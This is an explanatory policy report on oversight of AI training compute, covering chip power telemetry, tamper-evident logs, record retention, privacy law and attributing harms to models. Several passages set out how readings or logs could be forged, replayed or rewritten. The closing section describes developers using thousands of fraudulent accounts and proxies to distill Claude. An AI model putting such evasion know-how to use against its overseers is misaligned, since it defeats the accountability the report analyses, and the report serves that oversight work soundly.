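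Software readings are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the software. A customer on a virtual machine doesn't control the provider's layer underneath, so the provider can rely on its own readings. On bare metal, the customer controls everything that produces the readings. When a developer owns the data center, a regulator would be relying on readings the developer could invent or replay from an earlier, permitted job.

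Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured from outside, clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recording the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's weights. The drop occurs because this step, which is absent from inference, mostly involves moving data in memory.

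An inspector's own probe is much harder to fool than software, but somebody has to install it and make sure nobody interferes with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for a way to avoid relying on untrusted readings without new equipment. It notes that virtualization hides many of a chip's low-level signals, and proposes measuring how quickly the chip finishes set tasks and moves data through its memory. It presents these measurements as supporting evidence without a cryptographic guarantee.

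Both classification experiments were much smaller than a frontier run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight. Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference, because developers now do much of their training by having a model produce large numbers of answers, which is inference, and rewarding the good ones. The methods are most useful alongside an access record. For example, the log shows which account started 5,000 machines, and the power data suggest that those machines spent the next month training a model.

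### Making changes to a log detectable

A log is poor evidence if the suspect could have edited it. Providers partly address this by storing a hash, a short number calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, unless someone changes it, even by a single character. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so the last hash depends on the whole log.

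A toy hash chain can treat the time of each log entry as a number, so 3:05 becomes 305. Each new hash is the remainder when 17 × time + 31 × previous hash is divided by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05, create user "backup" | 17 × 305 + 31 × 0 = 5,185 | 200 |
| 3:09, start 64 machines | 17 × 309 + 31 × 200 = 11,453 | 486 |
| 3:40, delete user "backup" | 17 × 340 + 31 × 486 = 20,846 | 906 |

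If an intruder changes 3:09 to 5:09, the second hash becomes 895 and the last becomes 624. If the intruder deletes the middle entry, the last hash is 16. Anyone who wrote down 906 beforehand can tell that the log has changed, even without a copy of the original. The toy calculation covers only the times, and a forger could soon find another log that ends in 906. Real hash functions cover every character and have so many possible results that finding a match is hopeless in practice.

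The intruder could still recalculate the whole chain and replace 906 with 624. To prevent this, somebody has to sign the last hash or keep it out of the intruder's reach. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the company hashes every log file it delivers. Once an hour it produces a "digest" file that lists those hashes and includes the previous digest's signature. AWS signs the new digest with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. AWS says the checking program works backward through the digests and, if one is missing, reports the period it can't verify.

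This protection applies only to logs that a customer has chosen to store for itself. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says that the feature is on by default for logs set up on the website, but that customers who use the command line have to turn it on. It also protects a log only from the moment AWS delivers it, so if someone used a stolen key, the log will still contain an entry that points to the wrong person.

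To check a single entry in a long chain, an investigator needs everything that follows it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, A to D, the root combines the hash of A and B with the hash of C and D. To prove that C was in the log, the provider supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The investigator recalculates the root and compares it with the one on file. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes only about 20 hashes.

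A Merkle tree would suit customer records because a provider could prove one entry without revealing the others. But the provider should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, or an investigator could guess a likely neighboring entry and test the guess against its hash. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees on a large scale.

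A provider that holds the signing key for its logs can rewrite an old log and sign the new version. An outside timestamp makes this much harder. Each hour, the provider sends the log's root hash to an independent service, which adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. The service learns nothing about the customers, because it receives only a hash. If the provider later changes an entry from March, the new root hash won't match the one timestamped in March. The provider could still falsify an entry before sending the next root hash, so shorter intervals give it less time to do so.

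Hashes and timestamps can reveal that a log entry was deleted but can't restore it, so it also matters who can delete entries. A common precaution is to send logs to a separate account, with permissions set so that no one can both start machines and delete logs. Google lets customers lock a log store against changes and deletion until the retention period for its entries ends.

Most of these tools protect an honest customer from an intruder or a dishonest employee. They help much less when the customer is the suspect, because a customer that set up a log can usually stop it. CoreWeave's storage logs, for example, sit in a storage area that the customer manages. The automatic logs at AWS, Microsoft and Google are better evidence against a customer, because the customer can't alter them. If an AWS customer deletes its own log, the default history records the deletion, and an investigator can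 find that entry for 90 days.

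## How long to keep the records, and the cost to privacy

Suppose a developer rents a cluster in 2026, trains a model in three months and copies out the weights, and somebody misuses the model in 2030. By then AWS, Microsoft and Google would have deleted their default logs of the rental, or at least stopped showing them to customers, and the identity file might be gone too. A provider could avoid this by keeping everything for decades, but it would then hold a growing store of passport details, addresses and login times, nearly all of it about people who have done nothing wrong.

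A rough calculation shows how the costs and benefits change with time. Say a provider adds records on 10,000 people a year, keeps each record for T years, and has a 2 percent chance each year of a breach that exposes the whole store. The expected number of people exposed per year is

0.02 × 10,000 × T

which is 400 if T is two years and 1,400 if it is seven. For the benefit, suppose that half of all harms come to light within two years of training, half of the rest within the next two, and so on. The share that investigators could still look into is then

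1 − 2^(−T/2)

or 50 percent at two years, 91 percent at seven and 99 percent at fourteen. Each additional year adds the same exposure but covers fewer new cases. These figures are invented, and nobody has good data on how long it takes for harms from AI models to surface. If the typical delay were six months, two years would be plenty.

### Reasons for two years and for seven

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would require providers to keep records for two years after an account is closed or last used. The bureau said this period was necessary for law enforcement to get the information if it suspected an account of hosting attacks. It did not explain why it chose two years rather than one or three, and it asked for other ways to provide "both immediate and long-term access". Two years may be enough for hacking, since victims often notice within months, but it is less clearly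 enough for a model that stays in use for years.

How long a provider holds records depends on when the retention period starts as well as on its length. A developer that rented from the same provider for ten years would have its identity records on file for those ten years and two more. A developer that wanted its records gone could close its account after training and wait two years. The agency also saw a problem with dormant accounts, and asked whether providers should have to collect the details again if a foreign customer returned after more than two years.

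SB 1047's seven years came with no explanation in the bill. The text on AGORA uses the same number for a quite different purpose, since developers would have had to keep employees' internal whistleblower reports for seven years. This suggests that the drafters chose a conventional period instead of estimating when harms would appear. (Whether the seven years covered access logs at all is unclear, as the wording of the clause left room for doubt.)

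The bill's rule for developers' own safety records was better because it linked the retention period to the danger. Developers would have had to keep their safety protocol, test results and audit reports for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. A compute provider would find such a rule hard to follow, though, because it doesn't know which model was trained on a cluster or whether anyone still uses it.

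### The Storm-0558 intrusion

An espionage campaign against Microsoft's email service in 2023 shows what happens when logs no longer exist or were never kept. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. A hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

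Microsoft's mail servers let in a user who presents a token signed with one of the company's secret keys. The hackers had obtained a 2016 signing key that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, and they used it to sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work for government and corporate mailboxes too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023 because it paid for a premium license that logged each time somebody opened a mail item, and its security staff had written a rule that flagged unusual entries. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same log. Microsoft switched it on for them after the attack, but a longer retention period would not have provided the earlier entries, because Microsoft had never collected them. The Commerce Department first heard that the hackers had taken data on June 21,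 and only later learned from other logs that they had been in its mailboxes since June 6.

In other parts of the investigation, the retention period did matter. Microsoft dated the start of the campaign to May 15, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, since the standard logs went back only 30 days. A more serious gap concerned the stolen key, which Microsoft suspected the hackers had taken in an earlier break-in, between April and August 2021, when they used an engineer's account to enter the corporate network. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* quotes the company as admitting, "Due to log retention policies, we don't have logs with specific evidence".

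Microsoft first theorized that a crashing program had copied the key into a diagnostic file that the hackers later found. It corrected its post, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), in March 2024 because investigators had never found such a file with the key in it. They had examined 46 hypotheses by then. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers got the key.

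If the theft took place during the 2021 break-in, it happened 22 to 26 months before the State Department raised the alarm. A log with a two-year limit would have covered only part of that period. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For some especially valuable logs, it thought ten years or more might be appropriate. For logs of ordinary access to customers' data, it recommended a default retention period of at least six months, at no extra charge.

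The comparison with AI is closest for model weights. A stolen copy of the weights, like a stolen signing key, remains useful to the thief for as long as it works, so a record of who read the files may be important years later. The Board's reasoning applies less easily to records of every customer's routine commands on rented clusters.

One part of the investigation went well because it was quick. The hackers had rented a virtual server from an American provider. On June 21, five days after contacting Microsoft, the State Department used legal process to get a copy of the server's disk. The disk contained valuable information about the attack, and analysis of a seized server also revealed another compromised account. Investigators didn't need a special retention rule because the data was still there.

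According to Microsoft's *audit log retention policies*, the company has kept standard audit logs for 180 days instead of 90 since October 2023, and premium customers get one year by default and can extend that to ten. The table compares these periods with others from the United States and Germany.

| Rule or practice | Records covered | Period | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Microsoft cloud defaults | Changes to rented infrastructure | 90 days | A commercial default |
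| German bill, 2026 | Which subscriber had which IP address | Three months | Identifying suspects online |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, general advice | Access to customers' data | At least six months | Detecting and investigating intrusions |
| US proposal, 2024 | Identity records and IP addresses | Two years after the account's last use or closure | Time for law enforcement to act |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, advice on keys | Access to signing keys | The key's life plus at least two years | Finding out how a thief got in |
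| SB 1047 | Records of the operator's actions, perhaps including access logs | Seven years | None in the bill |

### What the logs reveal about engineers

Someone can learn a lot about a person from a few months of times and IP addresses in an access log, even though the log contains no emails or code. Suppose an engineer named Jana works for an AI developer and logs in to its clusters most days. Her first and last commands show roughly when she works. In the evening she usually connects from an address that belongs to an internet provider in Zurich, so she probably lives there. In March she connects for a week from a hotel in Singapore. In June she stops logging in for four months, which could mean illness or a new baby. If a colleague's evening connections come from the same home address, the two may live together.

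This information about Jana helps investigate a harmful model only if she becomes a suspect. But the provider can't know in advance which engineer will become a suspect, so it has to log them all.

The same entries expose the developer's research. The number of active accounts shows roughly how many people work on a project. Commands that start and stop machines give the dates of training runs, and repeated restarts suggest that a run is going badly. The names staff give to roles and storage areas may reveal what they are working on. If a company usually released a model four months after shutting down its largest cluster, a competitor that knew this could use the logs to make a good guess at the next release date. This matters particularly when the provider also builds AI models, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do.

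A foreign intelligence service could also use the log to plan a theft of the model's weights. The log shows who can administer the cluster and when they are normally asleep, which would help someone steal a login and copy out the weights. A seven-year log would also include former staff who still have friends at the company.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that identity checks would be especially harsh on people living under repressive governments, who rely on the privacy of such services. That objection applies to the 2024 US proposal, which covered anyone abroad renting a cheap server. It is much weaker against a rule limited to companies that can afford a frontier training run.

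### When identity documents leak

Discord, a chat service, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers had reached its customer support records through an outside contractor. The hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The records contained these photos only because Discord checked users' identity when they appealed decisions about their age. The hackers also obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses and some billing details, and tried to extort money from the company.

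A user can change a stolen password in a minute, but replacing a passport takes weeks, and the new one will show the same date of birth. Criminals can use a stolen photo of an identity document to open accounts elsewhere, possibly with other compute providers. A breach of one provider's identity files could therefore make another provider's checks less reliable.

Compute providers would probably also use contractors. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said most of its members' systems can't check documents, and members would have to hire an identity verification company and connect its service to their sign-up process. One member estimated that this would take a small provider at least a year of engineering work and cost more than $1 million. The provider would also need secure storage for files on customers who left years earlier.

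A provider can reduce this risk by keeping a note of the document instead of a copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security required only "a description" of the identity evidence and of how the provider verified it. An entry such as "Swiss passport, checked against the holder's photo on May 4" is of little use to a thief. But if the passport turned out to be a forgery, an investigator would have no image to examine.

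### IP addresses under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who are identifiable, directly or indirectly. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether this includes IP addresses that change from one session to the next. A website that logs such an address usually can't tell whose it is, but the visitor's internet provider can. The Court held that the address is personal data for the website if the website has legal means it could reasonably use to identify the visitor with the provider's help.

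A compute provider usually logs the IP address next to a user name, so the entry is personal data if the user is an identifiable engineer. A company's name and the IP address of its office gateway are not personal data by themselves, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

The GDPR sets no maximum retention period, but it allows an organization to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, and to collect no more than it needs. The organization must tell people how long it will keep the data, or how it decides. It must also protect the data and normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Breaking the basic principles can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A retention plan with dates and a reason for each kind of record would therefore be much easier to defend than keeping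 seven years of logins in case they prove useful.

A provider also needs a legal basis for storing the data. A legal obligation can be one, but the GDPR recognizes only obligations under EU or member-state law, so an American rule alone would not qualify. A provider with European customers would instead have to show that it had a legitimate interest in keeping the logs and that the engineers' interests did not outweigh it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had tried to make its proposal consistent with international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exemption applied, but it did not say which exemption.

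The rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a plan to simplify digital law. The member states' negotiating position keeps the current definition but clarifies the rules on replacing names with codes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

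### The EU Court's changing view of compulsory retention

European governments have argued for two decades about a closely related duty, which requires phone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's communications for the police. A 2006 EU directive set the retention period at six months to two years. The Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, whether or not they had any connection to a crime. It also found too few limits on who could see the data, no objective criteria for choosing a period within the range, and inadequate protection against misuse.

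The Court extended this reasoning to national laws in 2016. In October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it made an exception for the IP addresses from which people connect. Governments could require companies to keep those addresses to fight serious crime, but only for as long as strictly necessary. The Court noted that an IP address may be the only way to find who committed a crime online.

The 2020 judgment also dealt with hosting companies, so it is particularly relevant to compute providers. The Court held that the GDPR, read with the EU's charter of rights, prevents a government from making hosting companies keep personal data about all their users generally and indiscriminately. A European law modeled on India's directions, requiring five years of records on every cloud customer, would therefore be open to challenge. A law modeled on SB 1047 would be easier to defend because it would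 apply only to the few customers with enough compute to train a covered model, though the Court has not ruled on a duty of that kind.

In April 2024 the Court allowed more retention in a case about a French agency that sends warnings to people who share copyrighted files. It decided that a government may require general retention of IP addresses even to fight ordinary offenses, as long as companies store the data in a way that prevents anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. Companies must maintain a "genuinely watertight" separation between the addresses and other data, such as names and records of what people did online. Officials may then link an address to a name in order to identify a suspect.

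An access record for AI compute would be hard to fit into this model, because its value comes from combining an account, an address, a time and an action. A provider could store these parts separately and join them only for a specific investigation. But its security team joins them every day to look for stolen logins, so the team would need a recent copy with the parts kept together.

The Court may soon go further. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) reports a September 2026 opinion by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, which advises the judges but doesn't bind them. He argued that the 2024 reasoning could apply to all data on people's communications and locations. He still considered the Belgian law before the Court unacceptable, because it required no real separation and let companies decide which data to keep and when to extend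 the period.

Privacy groups still dislike the opinion. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, see it as helping the European Commission, which announced in 2025 that it would assess new EU-wide retention rules. They also doubt that limits work in practice. The criteria in Belgium's law, which is supposed to target areas with particular security needs, cover almost the whole country. A compute threshold could become similarly broad if legislators kept lowering it.

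Germany is trying for the third time to introduce compulsory retention. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung* that a bill the government sent to parliament in 2026 would require internet access companies to keep records of which customer had which IP address, and to store them for three months. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a hearing on October 7, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill was still pending in mid-November.

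The German bill would affect how useful compute providers' logs are, although it would not apply to those providers as such. If a provider's log contains a home IP address from two years ago, investigators still need the internet company to tell them who was using it. Under the bill, that company could have deleted that record after three months. An office's fixed IP address and a user name remain traceable for longer. The case for keeping home IP addresses for seven years is therefore weaker than the case for keeping the customer's identity.

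### Whether compulsory retention helped solve crimes

Germany has provided the best natural experiment. Its first retention law, in force from 2008, made phone and internet companies keep data for six months, until the constitutional court annulled it in March 2010. In a study for the government completed in 2011, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law compared the share of crimes solved before and after the ruling, interviewed police and prosecutors, and looked at other countries. They found no sign that losing the data had lowered the share of crimes solved. Switzerland, which had required retention for about ten years, did not solve systematically more crimes than Germany.

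The study covered only a few months after the ruling, and police statistics did not record which cases had depended on retained data. Many of the investigators interviewed said they missed having the data. The national figures may have been too coarse to show a real benefit, or the investigators may have remembered the cases where they got stuck and forgotten those where they found another way.

AK Vorrat, a German group that campaigns against retention, published figures from the police statistics that look worse for the law. Police solved 77.6 percent of serious crimes in 2007, before the law took effect, and 76.3 percent in 2009. For internet offenses, the share fell from 79.8 percent in 2008 to 75.7 percent in 2009, the first year internet companies had to keep data. But reports of these offenses rose from 167,451 to 206,909, so police solved about 157,000 cases in 2009, up from about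 134,000 in 2008. The lower percentage doesn't show that retention was useless, since police solved more cases and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from changes in the crimes themselves.

The strongest evidence for keeping records concerns a narrower task, identifying suspects from their IP addresses. In 2023 Germany's federal police, the BKA, examined tips from the United States about images of child abuse. They could identify a suspect from the IP address alone in about 41 percent of cases, and estimated that this would rise to more than 80 percent if internet companies kept address records for two weeks. The estimate comes from an agency that wants the data, and identifying a subscriber doesn't always solve the case. Still, keeping the records could plausibly help, because the tips arrive quickly and the address is often the only lead. *Sicherheit versus Freiheit*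 (Kurmann, 2026) reports experts' doubts that the current bill would work.

These findings are only a loose guide to AI compute. Germany recorded about 1.4 million serious crimes in 2009. If retained data had helped police solve 200 more of them, the share solved would have risen by about 0.014 percentage points. No such study could detect that rise, yet 200 solved cases might justify a policy. A harm caused by a frontier model could also be rarer and far worse than a typical crime. The BKA's figures suggest that a short retention period can provide much of the benefit when investigators hear of a crime quickly, but they may not hear quickly enough if a model causes harm years after training.

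### Ways to keep less

If a provider collects a company's contact details instead of an employee's, as SB 1047 allowed, nobody can steal the employee's details from the provider. But an investigator then has to rely on the developer's internal records, which a guilty developer may have deleted. A regulator could require large developers to keep staff records for the same period, but the regulator would then depend on the honesty of the company under investigation.

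Alternatively, the provider can replace names and addresses with codes. A plain hash, the kind of short number used to detect changes to a log, is not enough for this. There are only about 4.3 billion IP addresses of the older and still common type, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in under five seconds and find the match. A safer method mixes a secret key into the calculation:

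code = hash(secret key, IP address)

Without the key, no one can reverse a code by trying every address. The provider can still see that the same code started a cluster on Monday and added a user on Tuesday. An outside custodian, such as a law firm or a public body, holds the key and uses it only on a court's order. If the custodian changes the key every month and destroys each key after two years, the old codes become practically impossible to reverse, even in forgotten backups.

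One drawback of codes is that a security team with a list of known hackers' addresses can't search old entries without the custodian's help. Codes also hide the country, unless the provider stores it separately. Patterns in the log can still identify people. Colleagues would recognize Jana from a log showing that someone works from Zurich, spent one week in Singapore and was absent from June to October. Under the GDPR, coded data remains personal data for anyone who can realistically reverse the coding. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that it may not be personal data for a recipient who can't.

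Staged deletion starts from the fact that not all records are equally useful or equally sensitive. A possible schedule for a large training customer might look like this:

| Age of record | Still on file | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | The full log | Nothing |
| Six months to two years | Logins, machine starts and stops, permission changes and large transfers, with codes for people and addresses | Routine commands and original IP addresses |
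| Two to seven years | The customer's verified identity and owners, with the date and size of each cluster | Everything about individual users |

With this schedule, an investigator in 2030 could still learn who rented the cluster in 2026, but not which engineer started it or who copied out the weights. Someone also has to decide in advance which commands are routine, and a request to list storage areas can look routine even when it is a thief's first step. A developer could make an exception for its weight files by applying the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice on signing keys and keeping the files' access log for as long as the model is in use.

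Limits on access protect the records while they exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that providers keep customer records away from outsiders and from any employee without a need to know. At a company that also develops AI, the people who train its models should certainly not have access. The provider should log each search of the records so that an auditor can find an employee who looked up an ex-partner or a competitor's cluster. These limits slow work, since an engineer who spots a suspicious login at night may have to wake a colleague with the right permissions. They also do little against a hacker who steals that colleague's login. The agency's proposal left providers free to share threat information with one another and the government where the law allows, which is useful for security but lets more people see the information.

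The most privacy-friendly option is to keep little by default. When the police suspect someone, they order the company to stop deleting that person's data, then seek permission to see it. Germans call this "quick freeze". *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by the Piratenpartei, a small party that campaigns for digital rights, presents it as the alternative to storing everyone's IP addresses. The method exposes almost nobody except the suspect. The State Department's quick request in the Storm-0558 case shows that it can work well while a server still exists. It fails if suspicion arises after the data has been deleted, which is the main worry with AI models.

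For frontier training, a provider could freeze a customer's logs before anyone is under suspicion, using Heim and Egan's proposed alert at 50 percent of the compute threshold as the trigger. A customer that trains at a steady pace and would reach 10^26 operations in 60 days sets off the alert on day 30. A provider with an ordinary 90-day log would still have every entry since the start of the rental, and could move them to long-term storage while other customers' entries expired as usual. A customer that takes a year to reach the threshold wouldn't set off the alert until about day 183, when half of its log would already be gone. The provider would have to freeze slow customers' logs earlier or lose their first months of entries. It would also keep nothing extra on a developer that stayed below 50 percent by splitting its work or by training a dangerous model with less compute.

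## Tracing a harm to a model and to the people responsible

Before anyone can be held responsible in court for a harm involving AI, an investigator has to connect the harm to a model, and the model to the people who trained or used it. This is called attribution. Each connection requires a different record, and compute providers hold only some of these records.

| Link | Record that can establish it | Who holds it |
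|---|---|---|
| Harm to model | Prompts, answers and commands, with their times | Developer or deployer, and partly the victim |
| Model to training run | Training job records and a hash of the finished weights | Developer |
| Training run to customer account | Bills and the control-plane log | Compute provider |
| Account to person | Identity file, access records, staff and device records | Compute provider, developer and internet companies |
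| Person to legal responsibility | Contracts, permissions, instructions and approvals | Developer, and whoever ran the model |

Investigators need every link in the chain, so tracing can often fail even when each link is fairly reliable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they could establish each of the five links in 80 percent of cases and that the links failed independently. They could then complete the chain in about 33 percent of cases (0.8^5). Perfect records linking training runs to accounts would raise this to about 41 percent (0.8^4). Real links don't fail independently, since a developer that deletes one kind of record has probably deleted others.

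The chain in the table leads to the people who made the model. If someone misused the model, a second chain leads from it to that user, usually through an account with the developer or deployer.

Normally only the developer can connect a model to a training run, by storing a hash of the finished weights alongside the run's job number. The hash identifies only exact copies. If someone has trained a copy further, investigators who have both sets of weights can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models come from separate training runs or share an ancestor.

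### The developer's duty in section 22603(b)(4)

SB 1047 covered the link from harm to model and the provider's records in separate sections. Section 22603(b)(4), in the text AGORA reproduces, required developers to take reasonable care that a covered model's actions, and any critical harms resulting from them, "can be accurately and reliably attributed to them". Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The word "critical" limits only the harms, so the duty also covered actions that did little or no damage.

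The bill let the developer choose the method. A company that serves its model from its own machines could keep usage logs, mark the model's output, or give its agents identifiers that other computers can check.

The duty covered "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and many fine-tuned ones. Other parts of the bill limited a developer's duties to derivatives "controlled by the developer", but this paragraph of the bill did not. A developer would therefore have had to consider copies that other people ran, but only "to the extent reasonably possible", and that extent may be small.

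A developer had to meet this duty before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. A model still in testing could therefore have acted on the outside world before its developer had to make those actions traceable. Several of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, though the gap had looked minor in 2024.

The two sections didn't link the developer's records to the provider's. A provider didn't have to record which model a customer had trained, and the duty to make harms traceable didn't mention clusters. A shared job number would have let an investigator match the two sets of records.

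### An invented case with all its records

In this example, a developer called Larkfield trains a model, L3, on machines it rents from a provider called Stonebridge. In September 2026 somebody uses L3 to open the valves at a water company, causing $40 million of damage. An investigator eventually collects these entries:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 14:02:11 | Water company's control log | Command "open valves 1–6" from 198.51.100.40 |
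| September 8, 14:02:10 | Larkfield's usage log | User U-5521; L3 sends "open valves 1–6" from 198.51.100.40 |
| August 30, 16:12:45 | Larkfield's settings log | "irosa" turns off the filter on commands to industrial equipment |
| April 12, 06:40:00 | Larkfield's model registry | L3 weights saved, hash 9c4e71, from job 118 on cluster HC-7 |
| January 15, 09:30:02 | Stonebridge's access log | Account 7741, session "mkeller", from 203.0.113.24, creates HC-7 with 6,000 eight-chip machines |
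| January 9 | Stonebridge's identity file | Account 7741 is Larkfield Inc.; purpose, model training |

The water company has only an address and a time. A public register shows that the address belongs to Larkfield, which runs thousands of customers' agents from it. Larkfield searches its usage log and finds the same command, logged one second earlier. It needs the matching text to pick out the request, because many others left the same address at about that time.

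Larkfield's registry connects L3 to job 118 and cluster HC-7, and Stonebridge's log connects HC-7 to account 7741. Stonebridge's bills show that 48,000 chips ran for 87 days. At 40 percent of each chip's peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, that is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If Larkfield claimed that L3 was too small to be a covered model, the bills would be strong evidence against that claim. But if Larkfield had deleted its registry, Stonebridge could show only that Larkfield had trained something large.

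The session name leads to Mara Keller, who orders machines for Larkfield and has done nothing wrong. The decision that probably matters legally is Ines Rosa's, on August 30, to turn off a safety filter. Stonebridge has no record of it because Rosa changed a setting in Larkfield's own software. An access log identifies people with rights over the machines, who may have had no say in how the company released the model.

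The investigator then has to find out whether Rosa acted alone, followed an instruction, or had a good reason. User U-5521 needs a separate investigation, which starts from the email address and payment card on file at Larkfield.

If SB 1047 had become law and a violation by Larkfield had caused the damage, the company could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train L3. At $5 per chip-hour, the training cost about $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $50 million. The provider's usage records would have helped to calculate the fine. Larkfield couldn't have shifted liability to users through its terms of service, because the bill made such clauses void. If Larkfield had placed L3 in an empty subsidiary to avoid paying, a court could have held the related companies jointly liable, but only after finding that they had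 structured themselves unreasonably to limit liability and that this would frustrate recovery.

### The same case with one fact changed

**The weights are on another cluster.** A thief copies L3 to a single eight-chip server at another provider and sends the valve command from there, so Larkfield's usage log has no entry for the attack. The water company's log leads to the other provider, which may be able to identify the thief's account. But nobody can tell which model the server was running unless police copy the server before the provider wipes it and find a file with the hash 9c4e71. SB 1047 would not have required this provider to keep records on the thief, because eight chips would need about 990 years to perform 10^26 operations.

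**Larkfield has released the weights openly.** Anyone can now match a copy of L3 to Larkfield, so the model is easier to trace to its developer. Finding the attacker is much harder, because thousands of people may have downloaded the files and passed them on, and an attacker who runs L3 at home has no account with Larkfield or a compute provider. The investigator may not even be able to establish that the attacker used L3. Larkfield could mark the model's output, but someone who controls the software around the model can usually remove the mark. Larkfield might still be held responsible for releasing L3, since the bill's definition of critical harm covered harms that a developer's release had materially enabled.

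**An intruder has stolen Rosa's login.** The records still lead to the right company, but the settings log contains "irosa", which identifies Rosa instead of the intruder. The investigator needs evidence beyond the login itself, such as the device used, an unfamiliar IP address, or a door record showing that Rosa was out of the office. Larkfield may still be responsible for protecting the login badly.

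Everyone at Larkfield connects to Stonebridge through the same address, 203.0.113.24, and uses the same role, in a session called "admin". Stonebridge's log therefore identifies the company but not Keller, and only Larkfield's gateway log might show whose laptop was connected at 09:30:02. This failure matters least in a case against Larkfield, because the company's liability for L3 doesn't depend on who ordered the machines, but it matters a great deal if prosecutors want to charge an individual.

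### What an IP address proves

A reliable access record with an IP address proves that a device using that address exchanged data with the provider at the recorded time. The address is difficult to fake. A sender can put a false return address on a packet of data, but the provider's replies then go to the false address, so the sender can't complete a login.

An internet provider can often link an IP address only to the person who pays the bill. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued a man for copyright infringement after someone used his internet connection to share a film. He ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could also use the connection. A US appeals court held that paying for the connection was not enough to support a plausible claim that he had shared the film.

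Mobile networks often put many customers behind one IP address at once and tell their connections apart by port number, a number attached to each connection. If a compute provider records only the address and time, the mobile company may find hundreds of customers who match. Executive Order 13984 and SB 1047 both called for records of addresses and times, but neither mentioned ports. Adding the port would cost very little and could make some records much more useful.

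If the IP address belongs to a VPN or proxy service that keeps no records, investigators can't use it to trace the customer any further. Some proxies route traffic through people's home connections, sometimes without their knowledge, so a customer whose IP address traces to a house in Ohio may be somewhere else.

Several clues together can be far more informative than one. Suppose one of 10,000 accounts belongs to a suspect whose VPN address, working hours and payment card are known. If 1 in 50 innocent accounts uses the same VPN address, the address leaves about 200 false matches. If 1 in 20 of those is active during the same hours, 10 remain. If each of those has a 1 in 5,000 chance of having the same card, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.002. A device's settings and software versions can narrow the search in the same way.

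This multiplication works only if the clues are independent. A reseller may run hundreds of accounts for unrelated customers from the same address, with the same software and payment card. All three clues would then match, but the investigator would have found only the reseller, who may not know which customer caused the harm.

### The accounts that copied Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an investigation that combined clues in this way. Three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers reached it through commercial proxy services.

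| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

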